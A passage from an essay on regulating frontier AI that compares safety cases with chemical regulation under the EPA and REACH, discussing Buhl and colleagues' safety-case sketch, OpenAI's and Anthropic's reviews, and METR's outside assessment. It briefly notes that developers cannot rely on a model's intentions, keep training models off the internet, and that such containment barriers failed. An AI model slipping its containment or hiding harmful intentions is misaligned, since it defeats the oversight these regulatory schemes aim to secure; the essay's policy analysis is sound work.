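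Regulators also have options between a ban and a paperwork formality. The EPA usually lets companies make poorly understood new chemicals under conditions, and an AI regulator could likewise let a developer release a poorly understood model to only a few customers, or release it without internet access.

### The safety case

Another answer is to let developers choose their evidence but make them explain why it is enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers adopted the method after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics said fixed design rules did not make companies think through the dangers of their own systems. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways, a regulator must approve the case before licensing a facility.

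Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts and sketch one for a public chatbot:

- **Objective.** The chance that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people is less than 1 in 10 million a year.
- **Argument.** A model would need certain abilities to cause such an event, and this one lacks them.
- **Evidence.** This includes expert opinion on which abilities matter, test results, reports from outsiders who tried to misuse the model, and a forecast of how far users could improve it.
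- **Scope.** The case allows for a year of better prompts and scaffolds and for a set amount of further training. If improvements go beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing, so the developer has the burden of proof. The scope states in advance when the proof expires, so it handles changes to the model better than a REACH registration would.

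The sketch depends on showing that the model lacks an ability. That becomes impossible when the model has the ability, or when the test is no longer hard enough to rule it out. The developer must then argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use the ability harmfully. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably for much more dangerous systems. OpenAI says it cannot fully rely on a model's good intentions during training, so it keeps models in training off the live internet. Barriers are easier to test than intentions, although OpenAI's barriers failed in July.

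Buhl and colleagues compare safety cases with fixed rules, and the chemical laws have experience of most of the points they raise:

| | Fixed list of tests | Safety case | Experience with chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping up to date | Goes out of date and is slow to change | Developer chooses suitable methods | REACH's main tests have lasted since 2006 because molecules do not change |
| Checking | Officials can see what is missing | Officials must judge an argument | A completeness check takes three weeks, while opinions on an authorisation can take more than ten months |
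| Outside scrutiny | Rules are public and fairly short | Cases may be long, technical and partly secret | About 95 percent of US notices for new chemicals contained confidentiality claims |
| Evasion | Companies look for loopholes | A weak argument may pass | Companies left out studies or replaced them with poorly justified predictions |

### What REACH dossiers suggest about safety cases

REACH lets companies justify leaving out a study, and the German agencies that screened high-volume dossiers could not judge many of these justifications quickly. A safety case for an AI model consists almost entirely of such arguments, so a regulator that checked it as lightly as ECHA checks a new registration would learn very little.

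Critics of safety cases have made the same point about other industries, arguing that a case can give false assurance because it is hard to write well and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective.

Authorisation is a closer precedent for AI than registration, because officials read each application before they decide. But the Commission still approved applicants who had not proved their case, until the courts stopped it. Careful review is therefore not enough if officials are reluctant to refuse, and they would be under more pressure to approve the most popular AI product in the world than to approve yellow road paint.

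OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they may not yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to release. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can stop its own product, but OpenAI both wrote the evidence and judged it. The Standard also reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had made them public. A safety case that relied on the company's own list of incidents would have the weakness that the DuPont case exposed in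 the duty to report substantial risks.

Anthropic gave METR 11 weeks, internal test scores and interviews with staff for an outside review, which was more than METR had expected. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing, and METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. A regulator could insist on seeing everything, but would still need time to read it. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so a regulator that took 11 weeks over each safety case would often still be reading when the next model was ready.
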